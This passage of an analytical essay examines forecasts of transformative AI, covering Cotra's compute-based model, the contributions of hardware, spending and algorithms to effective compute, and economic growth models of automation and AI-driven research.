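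The adjustment was reasonable in principle but went in the wrong direction. In the simple calculation, keeping the 16-month halving time would have moved the medium-horizon date from 2047 to 2041, and threefold yearly progress would have moved it to 2036.

Cotra said she had spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model. She considered her hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken", because experts publish detailed projections that she hadn't read. Yet the 2.5-year doubling time is close to what researchers find over long periods.

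When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. The simple calculation also gives 2030. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and five years of threefold algorithmic progress a year multiply that by 243, making it equivalent to 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. The medium-horizon requirement is about 250,000 times higher, which growth of 10.7-fold a year would reach in 5.2 years. The largest run would then cost something like $50 billion, well below Cotra's cap.

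Hardware prices hardly affect the forecast date on this path. If chips had stopped improving in 2025 and everything else had continued, effective compute would grow about 7.2-fold a year and reach the same requirement in 2031. In Cotra's original scenario, the same halt would delay the date by 19 years.

### The superforecasters' slower inputs

Another group had made forecasts that can replace Cotra's inputs, and in most of them the group predicted much slower change. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 31 or 32 of them answered each question Hadshar used.

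| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time of computing prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million by end of 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of FLOP required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Median date from Cotra's model | 2050 | about 2090 |

Their assumption that spending would grow slowly accounts for more of the 40-year difference than any other input. Many of them multiplied the current cost of a large training run by a modest factor, reasoning that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years. Cotra had instead asked how much a company could afford if it expected a transformative result.

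The superforecasters' figures soon proved too low. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 would cost $61 million, a level those figures would not reach until about 2031. On the same path, a $480 million run would arrive in the 2050s.

The hardware forecasts are harder to compare because the tournament asked about the retail price of widely used processors. The superforecasters therefore had no reason to include bulk discounts or gains specific to AI, such as shorter number formats. Some of them also used old data and forecast future prices higher than buyers were already paying. On algorithms, the superforecasters were closer to the truth than Cotra, although that question covered only image classification up to 2030.

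The superforecasters didn't believe in a date of 2090 either. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median answer was 3.75% when the organisers asked them directly. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, which is easier to meet than Cotra's definition. They also gave a 3% chance that growth would exceed 15% in any year by 2100. The chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070, so their answers on this subject deserve little weight.

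### Which driver matters most now

Sales of AI chips show how the industry as a whole is growing. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Chips have improved 1.49-fold per dollar each year, so spending on them must have grown about

2.5 / 1.49 = 1.7-fold a year.

The hardware figure covers 2023 to 2025, while the sales figure runs from 2024 into 2026. Average performance per dollar rose 61% a year between the last quarters of 2023 and 2025, which would mean that spending grew only 1.55-fold a year. Hardware and spending have therefore contributed about equally to the growth in sales.

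Sales grew much faster in 2023, roughly sixfold a year, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The total stock of AI computing, which includes chips sold in earlier years, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

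The leading laboratories' spending on computing has grown faster than the market. Anthropic's is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, as You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These sums cover research and serving customers as well as training. A laboratory's spending can grow faster than the market only if it takes a larger share of the market, which has to stop at some point.

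Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of about five a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Better chips account for a factor of 1.49 a year, and higher spending and longer runs account for the remaining factor of about 3.4.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and assumed that

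C = k × ln(training FLOP) + b.

Here k is the gain in capability from more computing, and b measures the quality of the methods. To separate the two, they looked at families of models that Meta had trained at several sizes with the same recipe. Within a family b stays the same, so any difference in score comes from computing. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given score fell by a factor of

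e^(0.297 / 0.168) = 5.9, or about sixfold a year.

The result depends heavily on k, which Ho and colleagues could estimate from only three families. One gives fourfold progress, another fivefold and the third twentyfold. Allowing for error within each family widens the range to 1 to 50 times. One check supports the central estimate. The best models gained 0.55 points a year in total, so computing must have supplied the other 0.25. With the same k, this requires about 4.5 times as much computing each year, which is close to the fivefold growth in training runs.

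The prices users pay give a lower figure. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found that the price of reaching a given score in science, mathematics or programming fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked only at open-weight models, which carry little markup because any company can host them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about threefold a year. Prices fell much faster for hard tasks than for easy ones, at 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores on a science test and 1.7-fold for the lowest. This fits Alexander's explanation of what went wrong with the AlexNet figure.

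The study measures the cost of running models, so it only indirectly supports a threefold rate for training. Running the best models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year over the same period, because developers made them larger and had them reason for longer.

The table divides the growth in effective compute among its sources. Each source's share is the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the logarithm of the total growth factor.

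| Source | Growth per year | Share if algorithms improve 3-fold | Share if algorithms improve 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip price-performance | 1.49-fold | 15% | 12% |
| Higher spending and longer runs | 3.4-fold | 45% | 36% |
| Algorithms | 3- or 6-fold | 41% | 53% |

Price-performance comes last in either case. Algorithms and spending are close enough that the ranking between them depends on which estimate one believes.

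Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He has seen data that outsiders haven't. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of what Grok 4 took a year earlier, though the largest models may have used more, as a commenter points out in backslashN's *Shortform* (2026). Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. If he is right, outside researchers have attributed to computing some gains that came from better methods, and the sixfold estimate may be too low.

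The table's shares also leave out what cheaper chips contribute to algorithmic progress. Many new methods help only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a method saves 10% in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Developers can't benefit from such a method until they can afford the larger run. Researchers also need computing to test ideas, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

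Spending looks like the first of the three to slow down. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter (*AI data centers*). After that, the companies would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep expanding at the same pace. Anthropic's spending of about $40 billion a year would pass 1% of US GDP by early 2028 if it kept growing fourfold each year. That spending covers all of the company's computing, not a single training run, but it suggests that Cotra's cap could limit spending more than ten years earlier than she expected.

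Chip prices would then matter more. If each year spending grew only 3% and algorithms improved threefold, hardware would supply about a quarter of the growth in effective compute. If algorithmic progress also slowed to Cotra's rate, hardware would supply more than half.

### How later models treat hardware prices

Epoch AI published an interactive model in 2023 that follows Cotra's method but estimates the requirement from data on language models. It starts from a published scaling law, which predicts how well a model imitates human text:

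L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β).

L is the average error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited computing, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The smaller the other two terms are, the more text a judge needs to read before telling the model from a human. Epoch AI estimates how much computing it would take for the judge to need a text as long as a scientific paper. A model that good could presumably write papers as a scientist does, so this amount of computing is a rough upper limit on what transformative AI needs.

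The model gives a median date of 2029 and a 57% chance by 2030. Like Cotra's, it caps the cost of a training run at a share of output, here between about 0.01% and 1.5% of gross world product. It draws each input from a range instead of fixing one value. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for the price trend and for algorithmic progress.

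The model's treatment of hardware is less convincing. It projects how fast the best GPUs will become but keeps the price of a GPU at $5,000. This price gives a sensible figure for 2023, when a dollar bought 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in practice. But the prices of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs have risen about 15% a year, so holding the price constant makes the projected FLOP per dollar grow too quickly.

Another assumption, which works in the opposite direction, is that a GPU's useful life in years is 1.2 / (r + 0.1), where r is the yearly improvement in speed. At 30% a year, owners replace their chips after three years. If progress stopped, they would keep them for 12, and each chip would do four times as much work for the same price. A halt in hardware progress would therefore bring a one-off gain of two doublings, equal to five years of progress at Cotra's pace. This is plausible as long as the chips last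 and their owners can pay for the electricity.

In Davidson's model, hardware progress depends on research, so AI can speed it up. Forecasts based on capability trends leave out hardware prices. Ho and colleagues extend the trend in their capability score, which rises by 0.55 points a year, and convert the score into the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete. They project tasks of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The method needs no estimate of required FLOP, but it assumes that computing, spending and algorithms will together keep producing the same yearly gain. If chips or budgets grew more slowly, forecasters would notice only after scores had fallen below the trend.

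### Can anyone know the requirement?

The oldest objection to Cotra's method is that nobody can know how much computing transformative AI needs. Her anchors range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for early warnings about AI risk, didn't trust any of them. He expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant.

Astral Codex Ten partly defends the forecast, arguing that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out and that a model with only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same date. No new approach has replaced large neural networks either, although models that reason at length before answering produced a jump in 2024. But Yudkowsky's broader conclusion, that transformative AI would arrive well before 2050, has held up better than Cotra's median. He expected either existing methods to work sooner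 than she thought or the search for better ones to succeed.

The cancelling shows only that Cotra's average is close to her favourite anchor, not that the anchor is right. Alexander also argues that the short horizon is no longer plausible, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours. But Cotra's horizon concerns how quickly a model gets useful feedback in training, which is different from the length of a task. A model that learned entirely from quick feedback might still be able to do a day's work.

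The objection matters less when effective compute grows quickly. With Cotra's inputs, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by 2.6 years before the spending cap and 3.9 years after it. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the same error moves the date by one year. A forecaster who starts in 2025 and is unsure whether the requirement is 10³² or 10³⁷ FLOP would then have a range from about 2028 to 2033, instead of 2039 to 2057. The narrower range depends on spending growth and algorithmic progress continuing at their recent pace until 2033. At that pace, the largest training run would cost more than $500 billion by then, so a developer who needed 10³⁷ FLOP would probably reach its budget limit first and have to wait for better chips and algorithms.

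## How growth changes if computers replace workers

Once a developer can afford to train a transformative model, how fast output grows depends on how well machines can replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, and predicted growth differs greatly depending on whether the elasticity is above or below one.

### The elasticity of substitution

Suppose an economy produces output Y from computer capital C and labour L:

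Y = (½ × C^r + ½ × L^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is roughly the percentage by which firms increase the number of machines per worker when machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% fall in price leads firms to use about 5% more machines, so they spend less on machines. With an elasticity of 2, they use about 20% more and spend more. With an elasticity of exactly 1, spending stays the same and the formula becomes Y = √(C × L).

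The table starts from one unit of each input and one unit of output. Labour then stays fixed while machines multiply.

| Elasticity | Output with 100 units of machines | Output with a million units | Machines' share of income at 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | 91% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed two, because every product needs some labour and the supply of labour is fixed. As machines become plentiful, an extra one adds almost nothing to output, and nearly all income goes to workers. With an elasticity of 2, adding machines is enough to sustain growth. Output eventually grows as fast as the stock of machines, and nearly all income goes to their owners.

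### From helping workers to replacing them

Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), built a model in which computers first help workers and later replace them. Output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ.

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, such as factories and roads. Labour includes people and any machines that can do a person's job. Hanson sets the exponents at 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. These values are deliberately cautious. They add up to 0.77, so doubling all three inputs raises output by only 71%.

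At first, a machine that could do a person's job costs far more than the person, so nobody buys one. Ordinary computers make workers more productive, and wages rise in line with output per person, while the price of computers halves every two years. Suppose a machine worker initially costs $1 million a year and a person earns $50,000. If wages rise 2.8% a year, as in Hanson's example, the machine becomes cheaper after about eight years.

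Once computers can replace workers, firms buy them whenever they cost less than people. Human wages can't stay above the cost of a machine worker, so as that cost halves every two years, wages do too. People can still get richer, but only if they own a steady share of the capital.

Growth changes because the number of workers no longer depends on births. Let a be the growth of technology, n the growth of population and p the rate at which computer prices fall. The growth rates before and after the change are

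before: (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ) = (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / 0.48 = 4.3%

after: (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ) = (1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / 0.23 = 45%.

The 34.7% is a continuous rate, equivalent to halving every two years. The results are also continuous rates, so 45% means that output rises 57% a year and doubles every 18 months. Output grows somewhat faster than computing improves because machine workers also help to build factories and other capital.

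Hanson's model links computer prices and economic growth more directly than any other model. In it, an extra percentage point in the yearly fall of computer prices adds 0.04 percentage points to economic growth before computers replace workers and 1.2 points afterwards. The table applies Hanson's formulas to measured rates of hardware progress.

| Doubling time of computing per dollar | Growth before | Growth after | Doubling time of the economy after |
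|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years (AI chips since 2023) | 4.6% | 52% | 1.3 years |
| 2 years (Hanson) | 4.3% | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 2.5 years (long-run trend for GPUs) | 4.0% | 37% | 1.9 years |
| 21 years (CPUs, 2015–2022) | 3.0% | 8% | 8.4 years |
| No improvement | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |

If chips stopped improving, replacing every worker with a machine would barely raise growth above its old rate, because nearly all of the acceleration comes from the falling price of computing.

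The assumptions about price are therefore important. Hanson treats a machine worker as a computer, so its whole cost, including any software or robot body, halves every two years. He also assumes that firms can produce new capital instantly and that it never wears out. Other capital has to grow as fast as output, so the world would need to double its factories, roads and power stations every 18 months.

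The model is less sensitive to a few jobs staying human, which might happen if customers pay extra to be served by a real person. If people keep a fifth of labour's original role, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. But this small effect depends on the model's equation, which fixes the elasticity of substitution between labour and other inputs at one. With an elasticity below one, the remaining human jobs could slow growth much more.

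Hanson also tried letting technology improve with experience, but the result is hard to believe. In this version, the economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months when machines take over less than 4% of labour's role. Past automation has replaced far more human work than that without a comparable jump in growth.

Explosive growth may not need falling computer prices at all. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, drop Hanson's cautious assumption and let output double when all inputs double. An economy can then save part of its output, buy more AI workers with it and produce more. By their calculation, growth passes 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than

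$150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that the economy saves. They estimate that the hardware to match a human brain costs about $15,000, which makes a savings rate of 20% sufficient. Many countries save that much. Price still affects how fast growth is, since halving the cost of an AI worker makes growth about 1.6 times as fast in this model. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

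### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus looked for signs of such a change in US data. He defines an economic singularity as growth of more than 20% a year and argues that it requires an elasticity of substitution above one between information capital, such as computers and software, and other inputs. In his simulation, labour is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades, passes 20% when capital's share of income reaches about 80%, and exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Workers get a tiny share of output, but output grows so fast that their wages are rising 200% a year by year 80.

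Nordhaus published the paper in 2021. The results below come from his 2017 version, whose data end around 2015.

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above one | Close to one, and the data can't show which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Failed |
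| Capital's share of income rises | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed, but 80% is due only around 2100 |
| Capital grows faster than output | The ratio of capital to output has fallen slowly since 1960 | Failed |
| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Rising, though the share of computers themselves had begun to fall | Passed, but more than a century away |
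| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | No broad sign of it in industries that use information technology | Failed |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson took the results as evidence against this particular model. His own model suggests that the tests might also give almost no warning. In its simplest version, capital's share of income is constant and growth is steady until machine workers become cheaper than people. In a version where machines take over jobs gradually, they can go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in four years. Extrapolating at half a percentage point a year means assuming that the change will be slow. The tests are therefore good evidence that no singularity had begun by 2015, but weak evidence about when one might begin.

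Later data are more mixed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators, including three of Nordhaus's. In July 2026 the lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation.

| Rating in July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
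| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, output per hour and energy use; two measures of how far supply chains run without labour |

A "strong" rating means less than it seems to, because the lab compares each indicator with its level in 2010 instead of its earlier trend. A share that keeps rising at its old pace can therefore earn the top rating, and both of the strong indicators are continuing old trends. The lab also dropped Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output, because in an automated economy each unit of capital might produce more and the ratio could fall.

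The lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, is more optimistic about productivity than its neutral rating suggests. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that he believes US productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies began to benefit from earlier investment in AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* gives reasons for doubt. Annual growth in labour input was about 1.3 percentage points lower than in 2013–2019, while output growth hardly changed. New technology could explain this, but so could firms cutting surplus hours after the pandemic. Growth in capital input also fell, which would be odd if firms were replacing workers with machines.

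Investors have acted on larger expectations. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and that forecasters expected about twice that in 2026. They calculate that the investment projected through 2027 is consistent with a boom that would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. The firms risk bankruptcy if profits don't follow, so their spending shows how much they expect AI to earn, but it is little evidence of what AI has done so far.

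### Weak links

Machines have taken over one task after another for two centuries, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) explains this with an effect that the economist William Baumol described in 1967. When productivity rises quickly in an industry such as farming, its products become cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Spending shifts to industries that improve slowly, and the growth of the whole economy comes to depend on those industries.

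In one growth model, output requires many tasks that are poor substitutes for each other (the elasticity of substitution between them is below one). Capital does the automated tasks and people do the rest. Automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, while cheaper machines lower it, and the two effects can roughly cancel. Growth is steady if firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year eventually gives growth of 2% a year, because people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

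Making some tasks free raises output surprisingly little. Suppose a café has ten staff, and each meal needs an hour of cooking and an hour of serving. Five people cook, five serve, and the café produces five meals an hour. Then a machine takes over all the cooking at no cost. Output stays at five meals an hour if the cooks leave, and doubles to ten if they become waiters. Half the work is now free, but a faster machine can't raise output any further, because ten people can serve only ten meals an hour.

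The café needs cooking and serving in fixed proportions, so its elasticity is zero. Real economies have some flexibility. The table shows how many times larger output becomes when half of all tasks become free, starting from an economy where people do everything.

| Elasticity between tasks | Freed workers stay idle | Freed workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
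| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.75 | 8.0 | 16.0 |

If workers can't change jobs, output can at most double at any elasticity of substitution up to 0.5. When they can change jobs, that limit holds only if the elasticity is zero, meaning that inputs are used in fixed proportions.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. They cite studies that estimate the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7, lower than Nordhaus's figure of about one. The elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because the estimates for capital and labour also reflect firms' ability to automate new tasks when wages rise.

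Their most direct evidence is the share of total income that computers earn. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing grew enormously. This is what we would expect if the elasticity is below one. Nordhaus found a similar pattern in US consumer spending since 1929, where the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose share slightly. This slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

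All of this evidence comes from computers that could do only some tasks. It shows that improving a machine at the same tasks has limited value, but not what happens when machines can do the rest. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, the US private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023.

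The 87% is a rough estimate. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. By this measure, machines did 33% of private-sector tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and they improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation had been half as fast as these estimates, that minimum would drop to 0.1 percentage points.

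Jones and Tonetti then ask what would happen if AI did a third of the economy's work, roughly everything people do with their minds, at no cost and without limit. With an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise only 18% if the people AI replaced did no other work. If they all moved to the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, Jones and Tonetti's equation would give a gain of about 48%. Some may not be as good at their new jobs, such as an accountant who becomes an electrician, so the true figure would probably fall between the two.

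They also simulate future growth, with AI helping to produce ideas as well as goods. If automation continues as it has across the private sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If every industry automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and output becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks are never automated. In the fast scenario, machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, far below the 49% annual improvement in chip performance per dollar. Getting better at a job takes more than computing power, but the gap shows how little of the hardware trend carries over to the economy in the model.

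Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure for the fast scenario, 13% in 2040. Bayesian Investor still considers this far too low and expects at least 30% by then, mainly because they think automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey observes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that the two camps differ largely in how seriously they take such bottlenecks.

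Much of this disagreement is about speed. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. If that share fell to 5% and machines did everything else at no cost, output per person would be about 8.5 times as high with an elasticity of 0.3, because the same workers would be doing about a quarter as many tasks. Growth would average 4.4% a year if the change took 50 years, 11% if it took 20 years and 30% if it took about eight. It would then fall back to the slow rate at which people get better at their remaining tasks. Weak links therefore firmly limit how long explosive growth can last, but they don't rule out a short burst.

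### Multiplying tasks by savings

A simpler method avoids modelling growth altogether. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2024) estimated AI's effect over the next ten years as

gain in productivity = share of tasks AI takes over × average cost saved on them,

where the share counts each task by its value. With round numbers close to his, AI takes over 5% of tasks and does them 15% more cheaply, so productivity rises 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75% over the decade. Jones and Tonetti give his result as less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year.

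The rule is accurate for small changes, so critics have focused on the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) questioned several of them and got 0.7 points a year. If the saving stayed at 15%, AI would have to take over nearly half of all tasks to have that effect. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, object that low estimates are based only on models like GPT-4 and leave out what later ones will be able to do. This is a serious weakness in a ten-year forecast, because a share of tasks that was reasonable for the models of 2023 is a poor guide to the share for those of 2033.

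But the share of tasks can't explain the whole gap between Acemoglu and the forecasters of explosive growth. If AI took over every task in the economy and saved 15% of the cost, productivity would rise 15% in ten years, or 1.4% a year. The saving also has to grow, and it does when computing gets cheaper. Suppose an AI system does a job for 85% of what a person costs, and computing is its only expense. If the price of computing halves, the system costs 42.5% as much as a person, and the saving rises to 57.5%. For the original 5% of tasks, productivity would then rise by almost 3% instead of 0.75%. An estimate that holds the share of tasks and the saving fixed for ten years leaves out most of what makes AI different from ordinary office software.

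### Robots and factories

Jones and Tonetti give rewiring a house and looking after a confused patient at night as examples of work that people will probably do for decades. Machines would need capable bodies as well as cheap computing to take over this work.

Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 covers only the AI worker's computing. If each AI worker also needed a $50,000 robot, the cost would rise to $65,000, and the savings rate required for 30% growth would rise from 20% to 56%. Their equation also assumes that AI workers need very little other equipment. The US has about $424,000 of capital per worker ($70 trillion divided by 165 million workers). If investors divided their money between AI workers and equipment to maximize output, the equation implies that each $15,000 AI worker would have about $6,400 of equipment. That might be enough for office work but not for making steel. If the elasticity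 of substitution between workers and equipment is well below one, adding millions of AI workers to the same factories would raise output much less than the equation implies.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that industry would eventually catch up. They expect AI that can do research to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, though they expect less speedup in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. They think this progress would probably lead to explosive industrial growth too. Better technology could include robots that build factories that make more robots, and industry would then no longer need more people to grow.

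How fast such a system could double depends on how much equipment it takes to produce a year's output, and on how much of that output goes back into new equipment:

growth = share of output reinvested / capital per dollar of yearly output − depreciation.

Jones and Tonetti's model starts with $2.50 of capital for each dollar of output, 20% reinvestment and 5% depreciation. The table also uses 5% depreciation.

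| Capital per dollar of yearly output | Doubling time, 20% reinvested | Doubling time, 50% reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 23 years | 5.0 years |
| $1.00 | 5.0 years | 1.9 years |
| $0.50 | 2.3 years | 1.0 years |

At today's ratio of capital to output, a fully automated economy that reinvested 20% of its output would grow 3% a year, no faster than the present one. To grow 30% a year with the same reinvestment, it would need to use only $0.57 of capital per dollar of output, less than a quarter of today's amount. Longer working hours for robots could close some of the gap. Running a machine 168 hours a week instead of 40 multiplies its output by 4.2, which would almost be enough if it applied to all capital. But chip plants and power stations already run day and night, houses don't produce more when robots work longer, and equipment in constant use wears out sooner. The rest would have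 to come from cheaper equipment or from much higher reinvestment, which investors might choose if returns were high enough.

Construction time is probably a smaller obstacle. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years between investment and new capacity reduce growth only a little, because builders can start on the next factories before the previous ones open.

The Stanford lab has a measure that would show this kind of industry emerging. It is the share of spending on a product that goes to the owners of capital rather than workers, counted across the whole supply chain. A share of 100% would mean that machines were making the product, the parts and the machines themselves without human labour. In July 2026 the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share for any industry was below its peak from earlier this century.

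## How growth changes if computers do research

Machines that replace researchers can make the rest of the economy more productive, as well as adding to the workforce as other machines that replace workers do. A better battery design, for example, raises output in every factory that uses it. If some of that output is spent on more machines that do research, and their research raises output again, growth could keep speeding up. Whether it does depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and on what research and production need besides machines.

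### How research effort becomes technology

Many growth models describe the production of ideas with the equation

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−φ).

A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure as total factor productivity. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that fits the equation to the data. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if it is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how much harder ideas are to find as technology advances.

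Technology grows at a steady rate only if extra research effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty:

λ × growth of R = φ × growth of A, so growth of A = (λ / φ) × growth of R.

The ratio λ/φ is the return to research. Erdil and Besiroglu put it at 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, based on the work of Bloom and colleagues. At that value, research effort that grows 3% a year keeps technology growing about 1% a year. Each time technology doubles, maintaining the same growth rate takes about nine times as much research effort (2^(1/0.32)).

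If research effort stays constant, growth slows. With λ at 1, once technology had doubled, the same researchers would improve it only a ninth as fast. Growth accelerates if research effort rises fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty of improving technology, which can happen when research raises output and the added output funds more research.

Returns to research are much higher in some fields than in the economy as a whole. Epoch AI uses 5.2 for AI chips and 1.25 for AI software. At 5.2, research effort has to rise by only 14% after a doubling to maintain the pace of progress.

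### Why growth stopped accelerating

A simple test shows when this feedback is strong enough to make growth accelerate. Let output be

Y = A × X^d,

where X stands for all the inputs that people can get more of when output rises. If d is 1, doubling X doubles output. Suppose output rises 10%, and X and research effort rise 10% as a result. The extra inputs then raise output by 10% × d, and better technology raises it by another 3.2%. If the two together come to more than 10%, each round of growth is larger than the last. With returns to research of 0.32, this happens whenever d is above 0.68.

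Before about 1880, X included people as well as tools and animals, and land was the main input that people could not multiply. If returns to research were the same then as now, growth would have accelerated as long as land's share in production was less than about a third.

Once birth rates fell, a 10% rise in output still led to 10% more capital, but no longer to more workers or researchers. Output typically rises by about 0.35% for each 1% increase in capital, so the extra capital raises output by only 3.5%, and each round of growth is about a third as large as the one before. Growth continued because the population and the number of researchers kept rising for other reasons.

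The growth models Davidson examined suggest that growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century because birth rates fell, rather than because ideas became much harder to find. Given the measured returns to research, growth in those models would have kept accelerating if population had still risen with output. The fall in birth rates would have ended the acceleration even if ideas had been much easier to find. This is reasonable support for the birth-rate explanation, but the models already treat people as the main source of ideas.

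The returns are also uncertain. In an appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu use values from two reviews of published studies, which imply returns of 1 instead of 0.32. With returns of 1, growth would accelerate for any d above zero once research effort rose with output.

Other theories give less reason to expect acceleration. In a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto, research alone would make growth accelerate, but it also attracts new firms, which spread the research more thinly and keep growth steady. The same effect might keep growth steady even if machines did research. Davidson objects that the model requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, although many markets have become more concentrated, and that it implies a ban on new firms would lead to infinite output.

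### How machines could restart it

Davidson asks readers to imagine that Google announces robots that can do any human job for less than a person costs. Total labour would then be people plus robots, and output could be used to buy more robots. More output would therefore lead to more labour, as it did before 1880, when it allowed people to have more children.

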